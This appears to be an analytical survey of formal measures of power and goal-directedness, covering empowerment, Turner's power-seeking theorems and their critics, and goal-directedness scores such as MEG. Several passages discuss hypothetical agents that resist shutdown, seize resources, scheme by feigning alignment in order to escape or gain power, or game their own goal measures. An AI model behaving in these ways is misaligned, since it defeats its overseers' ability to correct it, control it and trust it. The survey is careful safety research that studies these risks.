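A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore lock them out of every room they might want and give them a board of switches. Adding more switches or more steps can make the robot's preference for this outcome arbitrarily strong. Several research groups have proposed empowerment, or proxies for it, as an objective for assistants that don't know what their users want. The example applies wherever people can influence many more things than they care about.

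Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high even when the person never gets what they want. Suppose a person has two goals and a button for each. Each button works 90 percent of the time and otherwise produces a recognizable failure, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Then someone swaps the wires, but the person keeps pressing the same buttons and never gets what they want. An observer who knows about the swap still learns just as much about the person's goal, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either. Individual power, which depends on the goal the person is pursuing, falls to minus infinity.

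For systems already in use, the paper derives another lower bound on revelation from interaction logs. Let P be the share of interactions in which users get what they wanted, and let K be the average number of goals, out of N, that an interaction happens to satisfy. Revelation is at least the KL divergence of a yes-or-no event with probability P from one with probability K/N. With ten equally common goals, an 80 percent success rate and two satisfied goals per interaction, the bound is 1.2 bits. The base measure here is how often a goal is satisfied by accident. The bound is also positive if a system thwarts its users more often than chance would, so one has to check that P exceeds K/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the bound to monitor whether people are gradually losing control, and warn that training a system on it would corrupt the measure.

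The toggle board is an artificial case, so simulations were also run on 1,000 random environments without traps, each with 50 states. In every state, a rational person has eight actions that lead with random probabilities to five outcomes, and each outcome is a goal. Over the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 percent of environments. Two unrelated scores would agree on one state out of 50 only 2 percent of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The state with the highest revelation was also, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Revelation and the floor agreed less often, in 41.8 percent of environments. The set-up favors agreement because it has no useless toggles or swapped wires, but the rankings still diverged as the numbers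 of actions and outcomes grew.

### Does a goal family solve the problem?

The toggles add no power under the goal family because whoever chose the goals left them out. If every complete history counts as a goal instead, a person at the board can bring about any of 512 histories with certainty, and a person with open rooms can bring about any of 13. Their individual power is then 9 bits and 3.70 bits, the same as their empowerment.

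A sensor that reported only which room the person is in would also have fixed the example, because the board would then have an empowerment of zero and the open rooms would still have 3.70 bits. Both fixes amount to deciding that the positions of the toggles don't matter.

Individual power is also more sensitive than empowerment to how one divides up the options. If a person's only two goals are tea and coffee, and they can attain either, they have 1 bit of power. Add the goal "coffee or a unicorn", which is a different set of states but just as easy to attain as coffee, and they have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding an unattainable goal must change nothing, but this goal is attainable, so the axiom doesn't apply. Duplicating an action, by contrast, doesn't change empowerment.

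Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a family can contain many versions of one goal and few of another, and that someone could exploit this. They suggest instead treating each possible state of the world model as one goal or, where different paths can lead to the same state, each possible continuation of events. That removes the unicorn, but the score now depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the model distinguishes seven patterns of foam on the coffee and chance decides which one appears, the person reaches each pattern with probability 1/7. With ζ = 2 the total is then 1 + 7 × 1/49 = 8/7, and their power falls from 1 bit to 0.19. Empowerment would stay at 1 bit, as would individual power with ζ = 1, but the axiom that rewards reliability rules out that value of ζ.

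The choice has therefore moved from the actions to the sensors and their resolution, and then to the list of goals. This is still progress for an assistant, because people can say whether they care about rooms or toggles and can object when a list leaves out something they value, whereas nobody has a considered opinion about the noise level in a simulation. Designers can also keep the list fixed while they compare interfaces. But that doesn't protect the list from the system itself, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot that maximizes individual power can game the choice of its own goal family.

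Judging the power of an unfamiliar AI system is harder because there may be nobody to ask which goals belong on the list. Omitting a goal gives it zero weight, and a plain sum weights the rest equally. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the sum with an average over a probability distribution on goals, which the robot would update as it learns about the person. Before the robot has learned anything, that distribution is a base measure on goals, like the distribution over reward functions in POWER.

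## POWER and the claim that most goals favor power

POWER measures how well an agent starting in a given state of the world could do, averaged over many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to examine an old worry in AI safety that capable agents with very different goals would all gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

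They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects the number of each state it visits. Rewards t steps away count γ^t as much as immediate ones, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V*_R(s) be the largest discounted total that an agent starting in s can expect. Then

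POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay put or move to a neighboring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k final states to choose from and γ close to 1, POWER is about k/(k + 1).

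The choice of D, the base measure on goals, can overturn this ranking. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Under that assumption anybody can win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually adopt. In their example, the left branch of a fork has two final states that are easy to find. The right branch has three, but an agent can reach two of them only by finding a single correct action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an ideal agent has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that will never find those two states has only 1/2 on the right, so the left branch is better for it.

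### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on the choice of D. They take any distribution and shuffle which state gets which rewards. All the distributions they can produce this way make up the original distribution's orbit. State s has more POWER than state s′ "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give strictly more POWER to s as give strictly more to s′.

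They prove that this holds whenever s offers a copy of the options at s′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every option at s′ into an option at s. If a distribution gives s′ more POWER, the same swap turns it into one that gives s more. No two distributions turn into the same one, so at least as many distributions favor s as favor s′. Similar theorems cover which action is optimal. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, these theorems compare the sets of final states (or cycles of states) that each action leaves open.

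Suppose going left leads to one final state, and going right leads to a choice of three. If the rewards of the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. Counting permutations gives the same fraction without assuming a distribution. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and 18 of them put the highest reward on the right.

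"Most" therefore refers to a count in which every permutation has equal weight. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote and add that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. If designers give an agent a reward of 1 for the final state on the left and 0 for everything else, the agent goes left, even though three of the four permutations of its goal favor going right.

Most permutations make shutdown suboptimal, but most also make it suboptimal for a robot to idle forever at any particular spot on the floor, so the count alone doesn't show that shutdown is an especially bad outcome. Shutdown differs in that it closes off every other final state, whereas a robot can pass through a spot on the floor and move on.

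Even when D is fixed, seeking POWER need not be optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3. Going through a state with many options can be a detour for an agent that already knows its goal and has a direct route to it.

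### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any procedure whose outcome probabilities depend on a parameter, such as the reward function used in training. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every parameter setting that favors A has n permutations that favor B, and no two settings share any of these permutations. In every orbit (the set of all permutations of a setting), at least n times as many settings then favor B as favor A.

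Suppose a simplified Pac-Man has three endings (a ghost, a cherry and an apple) with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Of the six permutations of these utilities, two make death by ghost the best ending and four make survival better, so n is 2. Even a procedure that picks an ending at random favors survival, although one that always picks the ghost does not.

A training method that is too weak isn't retargetable. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing the rewards probably can. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since much of their usefulness comes from being able to train agents for different tasks. That seems plausible, but it shows only that people could use such methods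 to train agents for goals that call for power, not how often they would.

The result also depends on what the parameter describes. Montezuma's Revenge has five actions, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that at the start, every action except climbing down kills the player. If rewards attach to the first action, the permutations rearrange rewards among the five actions, and four fifths of them favor a fatal one. If rewards attach to the final screen, the permutations rearrange rewards among screens, and most of them favor climbing down because a living player can reach far more screens.

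### Splitting a final state

The earlier fork has one final state on the left and three on the right. Suppose a finer description splits the left state into nine, which differ in some small detail that the agent can choose. Nine of the twelve final states are then on the left, so with independent, identically distributed rewards, going left is now optimal with probability 3/4. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the POWER of the left branch rises from 1/2 to 9/10, while that of the right branch stays at 3/4.

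Counting permutations doesn't prevent this reversal, because the permutations depend on which states the description lists. Three quarters of those permutations now put the highest reward on the left.

The split has this effect only if the agent can steer between the nine states and its possible goals assign them different rewards. The values in the table are for uniform rewards.

| What is on the left | Chance that going left is optimal |
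|---|---|
| One final state | 0.25 |
| Nine states, and the agent chooses one | 0.75 |
| Nine states, and chance picks one | 0.14 |
| Nine states that always have equal rewards | 0.25 |

An agent that can choose gets the best of nine draws. If the outcome is random, the agent's expected reward is the average of the nine, which is usually close to 1/2 and rarely higher than the best of three. In the last row, all nine states have the same reward as the state they were split from, so the split has no effect.

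Alexander Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's design fixes the states, so the theorems don't rest on subjective modeling choices. He previously thought they did. A trained policy receives an encoded observation and returns an encoded action, and these encodings determine which states the agent can distinguish. The claim that Pac-Man's game-over screen is really "5 googolplex" states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and anyone can check that it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

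This reply works well for Pac-Man, but it makes the tendency to seek power depend on the agent's interface as well as on the world. One of the critics Turner quotes imagines a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the critic concludes, all states have equal power, much as every square had the same empowerment once the sensors recorded all past actions. Turner suggests that a robot's camera images could serve as its states. Two images that differ by one pixel then count as different states and, under an independent distribution, get unrelated rewards. Hardly any designer would write such a reward function. Even after the encoding has fixed what an agent could care about, one still needs a weighting over reward functions to say which of those things it is likely to care about.

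In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) turns state splitting into a proposal for controlling AI. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. If we accept this conclusion, agents are easy to make harmless. Rejecting it because a sophisticated agent would see the states of Dreamland as nearly equivalent means giving up the assumption that made the single shutdown state look unattractive.

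Turner's reply commits him to accepting the conclusion for an agent whose encoding distinguishes the dreams. Thorstad has more sympathy for the other answer, which seems better. A trained agent's goals aren't drawn at random with a separate reward for each dream. But then they aren't drawn that way for the states outside Dreamland either, so the number of those states can't by itself explain why an agent would avoid shutdown.

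### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires might be random, and asks what would follow. Gallow gives every possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires, and assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it, and that they are independent of one another.

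Under these conditions, an agent facing a one-off decision between two acts is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to go on calculating digits of π and the other is to take humanity apart for its atoms. With three or more acts, the agent can be biased toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the numbers have a normal distribution, one act leads to a single world for certain, and two others each lead to one of nine equally likely worlds, with no world shared between acts. The certain act is the best of the three with probability 0.43, and each of the others with probability about 0.29. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst, because averaging over nine worlds makes both very high and very low values rare. The third row of the table above shows the same effect.

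Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and gaining power. Making oneself smarter may leave more to chance, because one can't foresee what one's smarter self will choose. For decisions made in stages, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later and toward preserving one's own desires. The first bias broadly agrees with Turner and colleagues, though Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias toward power in any ordinary sense.

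The one-off decisions are a weak test of whether random desires favor power. People want money mostly for what they can buy with it later, and a model of a single decision leaves that out. The relevant results are therefore those for decisions made in stages, where the two sides are closer than the title *Instrumental Divergence* suggests.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments mainly find a lack of support for the claim that most goals favor power, without showing that it is false. Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim, for an agent that moves through a decision tree with finitely many outcomes and maximizes expected utility. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney does not assume that utility is a sum of discounted rewards. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that must be symmetric,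 so that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, and regular, so that it rules out no region of possible utility functions.

Tarsney shows that several definitions of power make it a convergent goal under these assumptions, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose one option gives outcome A for certain and the other is a fair coin flip between B and C.

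| Typical utility function | Chance of preferring A for certain | Chance of preferring the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both distributions treat A, B and C alike, and adding a little random variation to each makes them regular without changing the probabilities much. Most goals favor the coin flip if goals typically have one jackpot, and the certain outcome if they typically have one disaster. Gallow's requirement that good and bad surprises be equally likely excludes both distributions and gives exactly 1/2. Impartiality between outcomes therefore doesn't determine what most goals favor.

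The dependence on the distribution weakens as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome does at least as well as it would with any other set of options, whatever its utility function. Suppose an attempt to gain such power succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the attempt is worth 0.99, so an agent would decline it only for an alternative worth at least that much. Tarsney therefore expects the convergence results to be most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. But an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy without the attempt has no reason to take the risk, so one still needs to know how common such goals are.

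### From most goals to likely goals

Even if power would help with most goals, an agent may not pursue it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that money would help most people, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that something would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but the theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go from there to seizing resources at others' expense.

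Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't account for the designers. The theorems show that one can permute a good reward function into many bad ones, but this tells us little about which function a careful designer would choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this claim of difficulty requires a separate argument.

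Thorstad's example is a man deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options, at −150 and −500, makes three quarters of the permutations of the values favor a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

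This example shows that a count of permutations can't serve as a probability by itself, but not that AI training is as reliable as a decent upbringing. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and he cites its refusal, for sensible reasons, as evidence that modern systems understand morality. But a model can describe the right reasons without acting on them when the stakes are high.

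In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only goals that are compatible with training, meaning that they give the same rewards as the intended goal on the training data. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or go to a state that it can keep returning to. If a compatible goal favors shutdown, swapping the rewards of these two states produces a goal that still fits the training data but favors staying on, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly.

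Whether most goals favor staying on depends a good deal on how shutdown is modeled. Turner and colleagues let the agent receive the shutdown state's reward at every step forever, whereas Krakovna and Kramar let the agent visit that state only once. With γ at 0.9, a reward received at every step is worth ten times the same reward received once. If the rewards for shutdown and staying on are both uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state visited once is optimal only when its reward is more than ten times the other, which has probability 1/20. If shutdown gave its reward forever, it would be optimal half the time. But if the rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, a shutdown state visited once is also optimal half the time, because shutting down avoids repeated negative rewards. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether most goals favor shutdown.

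Restricting the count to compatible goals answers part of Thorstad's complaint, because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. But the remaining permutations still count equally, even though training might be much more likely to produce some of them, for instance because they are simpler for a network to represent.

### Counting functions or parameters

Arguments of this kind also occur outside the theory of POWER. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Much of the dispute is about which reasons are strong enough and what to count.

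*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a counting argument about scheming that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while planning to escape or gain power. It can have almost any ultimate goal, while a model that isn't scheming must have benign motives, so there seem to be more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so neural networks should almost always fail on new data, but in practice they often do well.

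One reply is that functions are the wrong things to count. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Imagine a toy network with ten on-off switches that answers nine yes-or-no questions. If the first switch is off, the network says yes to everything. If it is on, each of the other nine switches sets the answer to one question. Suppose the correct answer is always yes, and training checks six of the questions.

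| What one counts | Number that fit the training data | Number also right on the other three questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Switch settings | 520 | 513 | 98.7% |

All 512 settings with the first switch off give the correct function, and so does one setting with it on. Counting settings therefore predicts success, while counting functions predicts failure. So a counting argument could be sound even though the one about overfitting fails.

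It doesn't rescue the argument about scheming, however, because a long list of possible goals doesn't show how many parameter settings produce schemers. That count also depends on how the network is built. Without the first switch, only one of the eight settings that fit the data is right, so the share falls back to 12.5 percent. For continuous parameters, "equally likely" depends on the coordinates as well, as it did for the cubes.

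Another reply is that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years developing methods that make them do so. That networks now generalize well doesn't show that overfitting was never a serious risk, and nobody can assume that equally good methods against scheming already exist. This is a fair reason for caution, but it depends on how good current methods are rather than on the number of possible schemers.

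A weighting over parameters does have one practical advantage over a weighting over goals. Engineers choose the distribution of a network's initial parameters, and they can train many networks from it and test how each one behaves. The results would reflect both the starting distribution and the training process, as a forecast about trained systems should. But the tests would not distinguish an honest model from a schemer that behaves well while being tested.

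## Goal-directedness as prediction: MEG and the comparison with random action

POWER begins with goals that a system might have and calculates how well it could achieve them. Other measures begin with what the system does and check whether a goal helps to predict it. This criterion comes from philosophy, where Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what an object will do. A cook uses rough physics to predict what happens to a pot left on the burner. Someone who sets an alarm clock assumes that it will work as designed, without knowing whether it contains gears or chips. For people, animals and chess computers, it is often most practical to work out what a rational agent in their position would believe and want, and to expect them to act on it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He argues that if it predicts a system's behavior reliably and in many circumstances,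 the system really has beliefs and desires.

That seems to include too much. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

The criterion therefore needs a comparison with what one would have predicted without knowing the goal. Dennett notes that a typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and knowing that the opponent wants to win narrows them to six equally likely ones. Knowing the goal then reduces uncertainty about each move by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. That figure assumes that someone who didn't know the goal would consider all 30 moves equally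 likely. For the lectern, Dennett made the comparison with ordinary knowledge about furniture.

### From the criterion to a number

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt turned the criterion into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The formula, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses uniformly random action as the comparison.

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves toward it with probability 0.8. To calculate MEG, someone has to treat the mouse's movement as a decision, list its options (left and right), and propose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation then has three steps.

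1. For every average utility the mouse could attain, find the policy that attains it while being as random as possible. A goal alone doesn't determine how competent an agent is, so this set covers every level of competence. In a single decision, these policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). With β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, with a large β it is nearly optimal, and with a negative β it tends to avoid the cheese.
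2. Pick the policy in this set that best predicts the mouse, meaning the one that gives the highest average log probability to what the mouse does. The best β is ln 2, which predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the average log probability under a uniform prediction, which is ln ½ = −0.69.

The mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the most that a single choice between two options allows. With several decisions, the formula adds up the differences:

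MEG = max over the model policies of E[Σ (ln π_model(action) − ln(1/n))],

where n is the number of options at each decision and the average is over what the system really does.

With a known utility function, MEG is Garrabrant's least disturbance with random action as the default, except that MEG doesn't become negative when a system does worse than random. The model policy that best predicts the mouse has the same average utility as the mouse. MEG is that policy's KL divergence from uniform action, so it depends on the mouse only through the mouse's average utility.

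When a system always succeeds in a deterministic world, the score equals Yudkowsky's optimization power measured against random action. The friend who drove to the airport through ten three-way intersections scores 15.8 bits on both measures.

### The list of actions

The uniform prediction is a base measure on actions, and it changes with the list of options even when the behavior doesn't. The following cases are derived from the definition and do not appear in the paper. Let q be the share of listed actions that lead to the cheese, and p the probability that the mouse gets it. The best model spreads p evenly over the actions that lead to the cheese and 1 − p evenly over the others, so

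MEG = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

| Listed actions | Leading to the cheese | Score when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 nats |
| 10 | 1 | 1.36 nats |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

The second row splits "move away from the cheese" into nine actions, and the third splits "move toward it" into four routes. If the mouse chooses evenly among these four routes and otherwise takes the fifth action, it behaves exactly like the uniform policy. But the score is 0 even if it uses only one of the four, because the utility function doesn't distinguish between routes. Empowerment didn't have this problem, since duplicating an action left it unchanged.

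Suppose the lectern's listed options are to stay or to move in one of four directions, and the goal attributed to it is to be where it is. It always stays, so it scores ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the highest possible score for a choice among five options. If staying is its only listed option, it scores 0. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly replaces the mouse with a stone whose supposed goal is to get cheese. If the stone's listed options are attempts to move, none of which has any effect, every policy does equally well and the stone scores 0. The result for an object that never moves therefore depends on whether the list contains movements or only failed attempts at them. Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern doesn't affect its score, because a uniform prediction ignores what is already known about lecterns.

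### Four proved properties

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that multiplying utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. This improves on Wentworth's softmax code, in which the number of bits grew with the unit of utility.

The multiplier may be negative, so avoiding a goal can count as much as pursuing it. A mouse that gets the cheese only 20 percent of the time also scores 0.19 nats with two listed actions. MacDermott and his coauthors accept this because such a record is just as unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could put a minus sign on scores for doing worse than random. Pursuit and avoidance can score differently when the listed actions aren't split evenly between reaching the goal and missing it. If one action in ten leads to the cheese, always getting it scores 2.30 nats, while never getting it scores 0.11.

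The second result is that MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that is uniquely optimal (or uniquely worst) reaches the maximum. That maximum is 13.9 nats for ten decisions with four options each, and twice as much for twenty. A longer task gives a system more chances to show evidence of a goal, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

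A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese, wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else does, so every behavior is maximally directed toward it. They concede that MEG is zero in this case, but argue that zero is then the highest score any behavior could get. That would be a problem for a score expressed as a share of the maximum, which would be zero divided by zero. It matters little for MEG itself, because a score of zero nats means that the goal hypothesis predicts behavior no better than chance.

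The fourth result concerns what the paper calls pseudo-terminal goals. If a system can affect a distant variable only through an intermediate one, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the distant one. Any utility function over next week's state of the world can be converted into one over tomorrow's state by giving each possible state tomorrow the average utility it leads to next week. If the system affects next week only through tomorrow's state, both utility functions rank its policies identically. Every model policy for the distant goal is therefore also available for the nearer one, so the best predictor among the nearer goal's policies is at least as good as the best among the distant goal's.

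Observers therefore don't need to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. But the theorem means that MEG can't show which link in the chain the system ultimately cares about. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this particular cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If eating the cheese is the only way to relieve hunger, the cheese scores at least as high as relief from hunger, even for a mouse that cares only about relieving its hunger.

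### Two experiments on a cliff

When the goal to test is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions. For large classes, the paper represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and his coauthors tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of blowing the agent one square further up. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1.

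The first experiment used an optimal policy with an increasing share ε of random moves mixed in. With the environment's own reward as the goal, MEG fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5 and 0.003 at ε = 0.7. With an unknown utility function over squares, it fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10 at the same values of ε, so a mostly random policy doesn't look directed toward any arrangement of rewards on the grid.

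In the second experiment, the policy was always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An agent is more likely to reach an easier goal by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. As expected, the score in the middle column falls by more than half, although it rises slightly at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path well. Similarly, a mouse that always takes the same one of the four routes to the cheese scores only 0.22 nats for getting cheese, but 1.61 nats for taking that route.

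A class that contains the true reward can't have a maximum below 37.8, so the first row's average of 34.3 probably means that the network didn't find the best utility functions.

With one goal square and the true reward, the optimal policy scores 37.8, but the policy with ε = 0.1 scores 2.4. MEG for a known goal depends only on average utility, so a few heavily penalized falls can make a policy score almost like a random one, even if at least nine in ten of its moves are optimal. The unknown-utility version allows more freedom to find a goal that fits the moves themselves.

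### What the variables leave open

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, as the paper acknowledges. If the utility function may refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would therefore reveal little. The score can be misleadingly low if the chosen variables omit the variable that the system's goal concerns. Dividing a variable more finely can also change the score. MacDermott and his coauthors recommend interpreting MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

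They also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose a maze has 20 four-way junctions, each with only one correct exit, and any mistake leads to a dead end. Two policies would both take the correct exit at every junction, but one enters the maze and the other turns away at the entrance. For the goal of getting through, the first scores more than 27 nats and the second practically nothing, although they differ in a single move. The second policy's skill doesn't affect its score because it never reaches the junctions.

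Conversely, a goal that predicts behavior well in familiar conditions may fail in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can happen even when observers know what a system maximizes and the system has learned the effects of its actions perfectly. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The AI could have learned either of two causal models that fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one, the first treatment now succeeds 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. Observers therefore can't tell from the AI's past behavior which treatment it will now prefer. Bellot and colleagues prove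 that observers can sometimes rule out a choice, and this tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data.

Calculating MEG also requires being able to run other policies in the environment, so records of past behavior aren't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large systems.

### Replacing random action with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had earlier used a comparison closer to Dennett's treatment of the lectern, between two kinds of explanation for the same behavior. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system takes the best action for it, apart from occasional errors. Each kind starts with a probability of ½, and Bayes' rule then favors the kind that gave the observed actions the higher probability.

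Each kind is a weighted mixture. In the general theory, Orseau and colleagues use the universal prior for both devices and goals. They illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is an agent even when it doesn't search ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

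| System | Compared with uniformly random action | Compared with simple devices |
|---|---|---|
| Lectern that never moves | Maximum score, if movements are listed | Device |
| Thermostat | 1 bit for each correct on-off decision | Borderline |
| Go network | High score | Agent |
| Random walker | 0 | Device |

The experiments used a grid with four colored balloons, each a possible goal with equal weight. The devices reacted only to their last move and the square in front of them, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table below gives the negative log of the probability each explanation assigned to the observed moves, in nats, so lower is better. The uniform column is the number of steps times ln 4.

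| Behavior | Uniform | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circling system is clearly a device. A comparison with random action would also give no evidence of agency if the balloons were the only candidate goals. But if a utility function can specify the desired position at every step, circling is the only way to satisfy one such function, and its MEG is the full 34.7 nats. The slow walker took a route almost twice as long as the shortest one, but it still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The random walker is classified as a device with probability 0.92, but only because there is no third category; uniform randomness explains its behavior better than either mixture does.

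The classifications also depend on what each mixture contains. One system first headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, and the agent explanation needed 30.3 nats to encode the system's path, compared with 64.5 for the device explanation. Without that allowance it would have needed 92.1, and the system would have been classified as a device. Another system followed the walls and was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues defend this result by saying that a simple reaction explains the behavior, but staying close to walls wasn't among the four goals, so the comparison was biased against the agent explanation.

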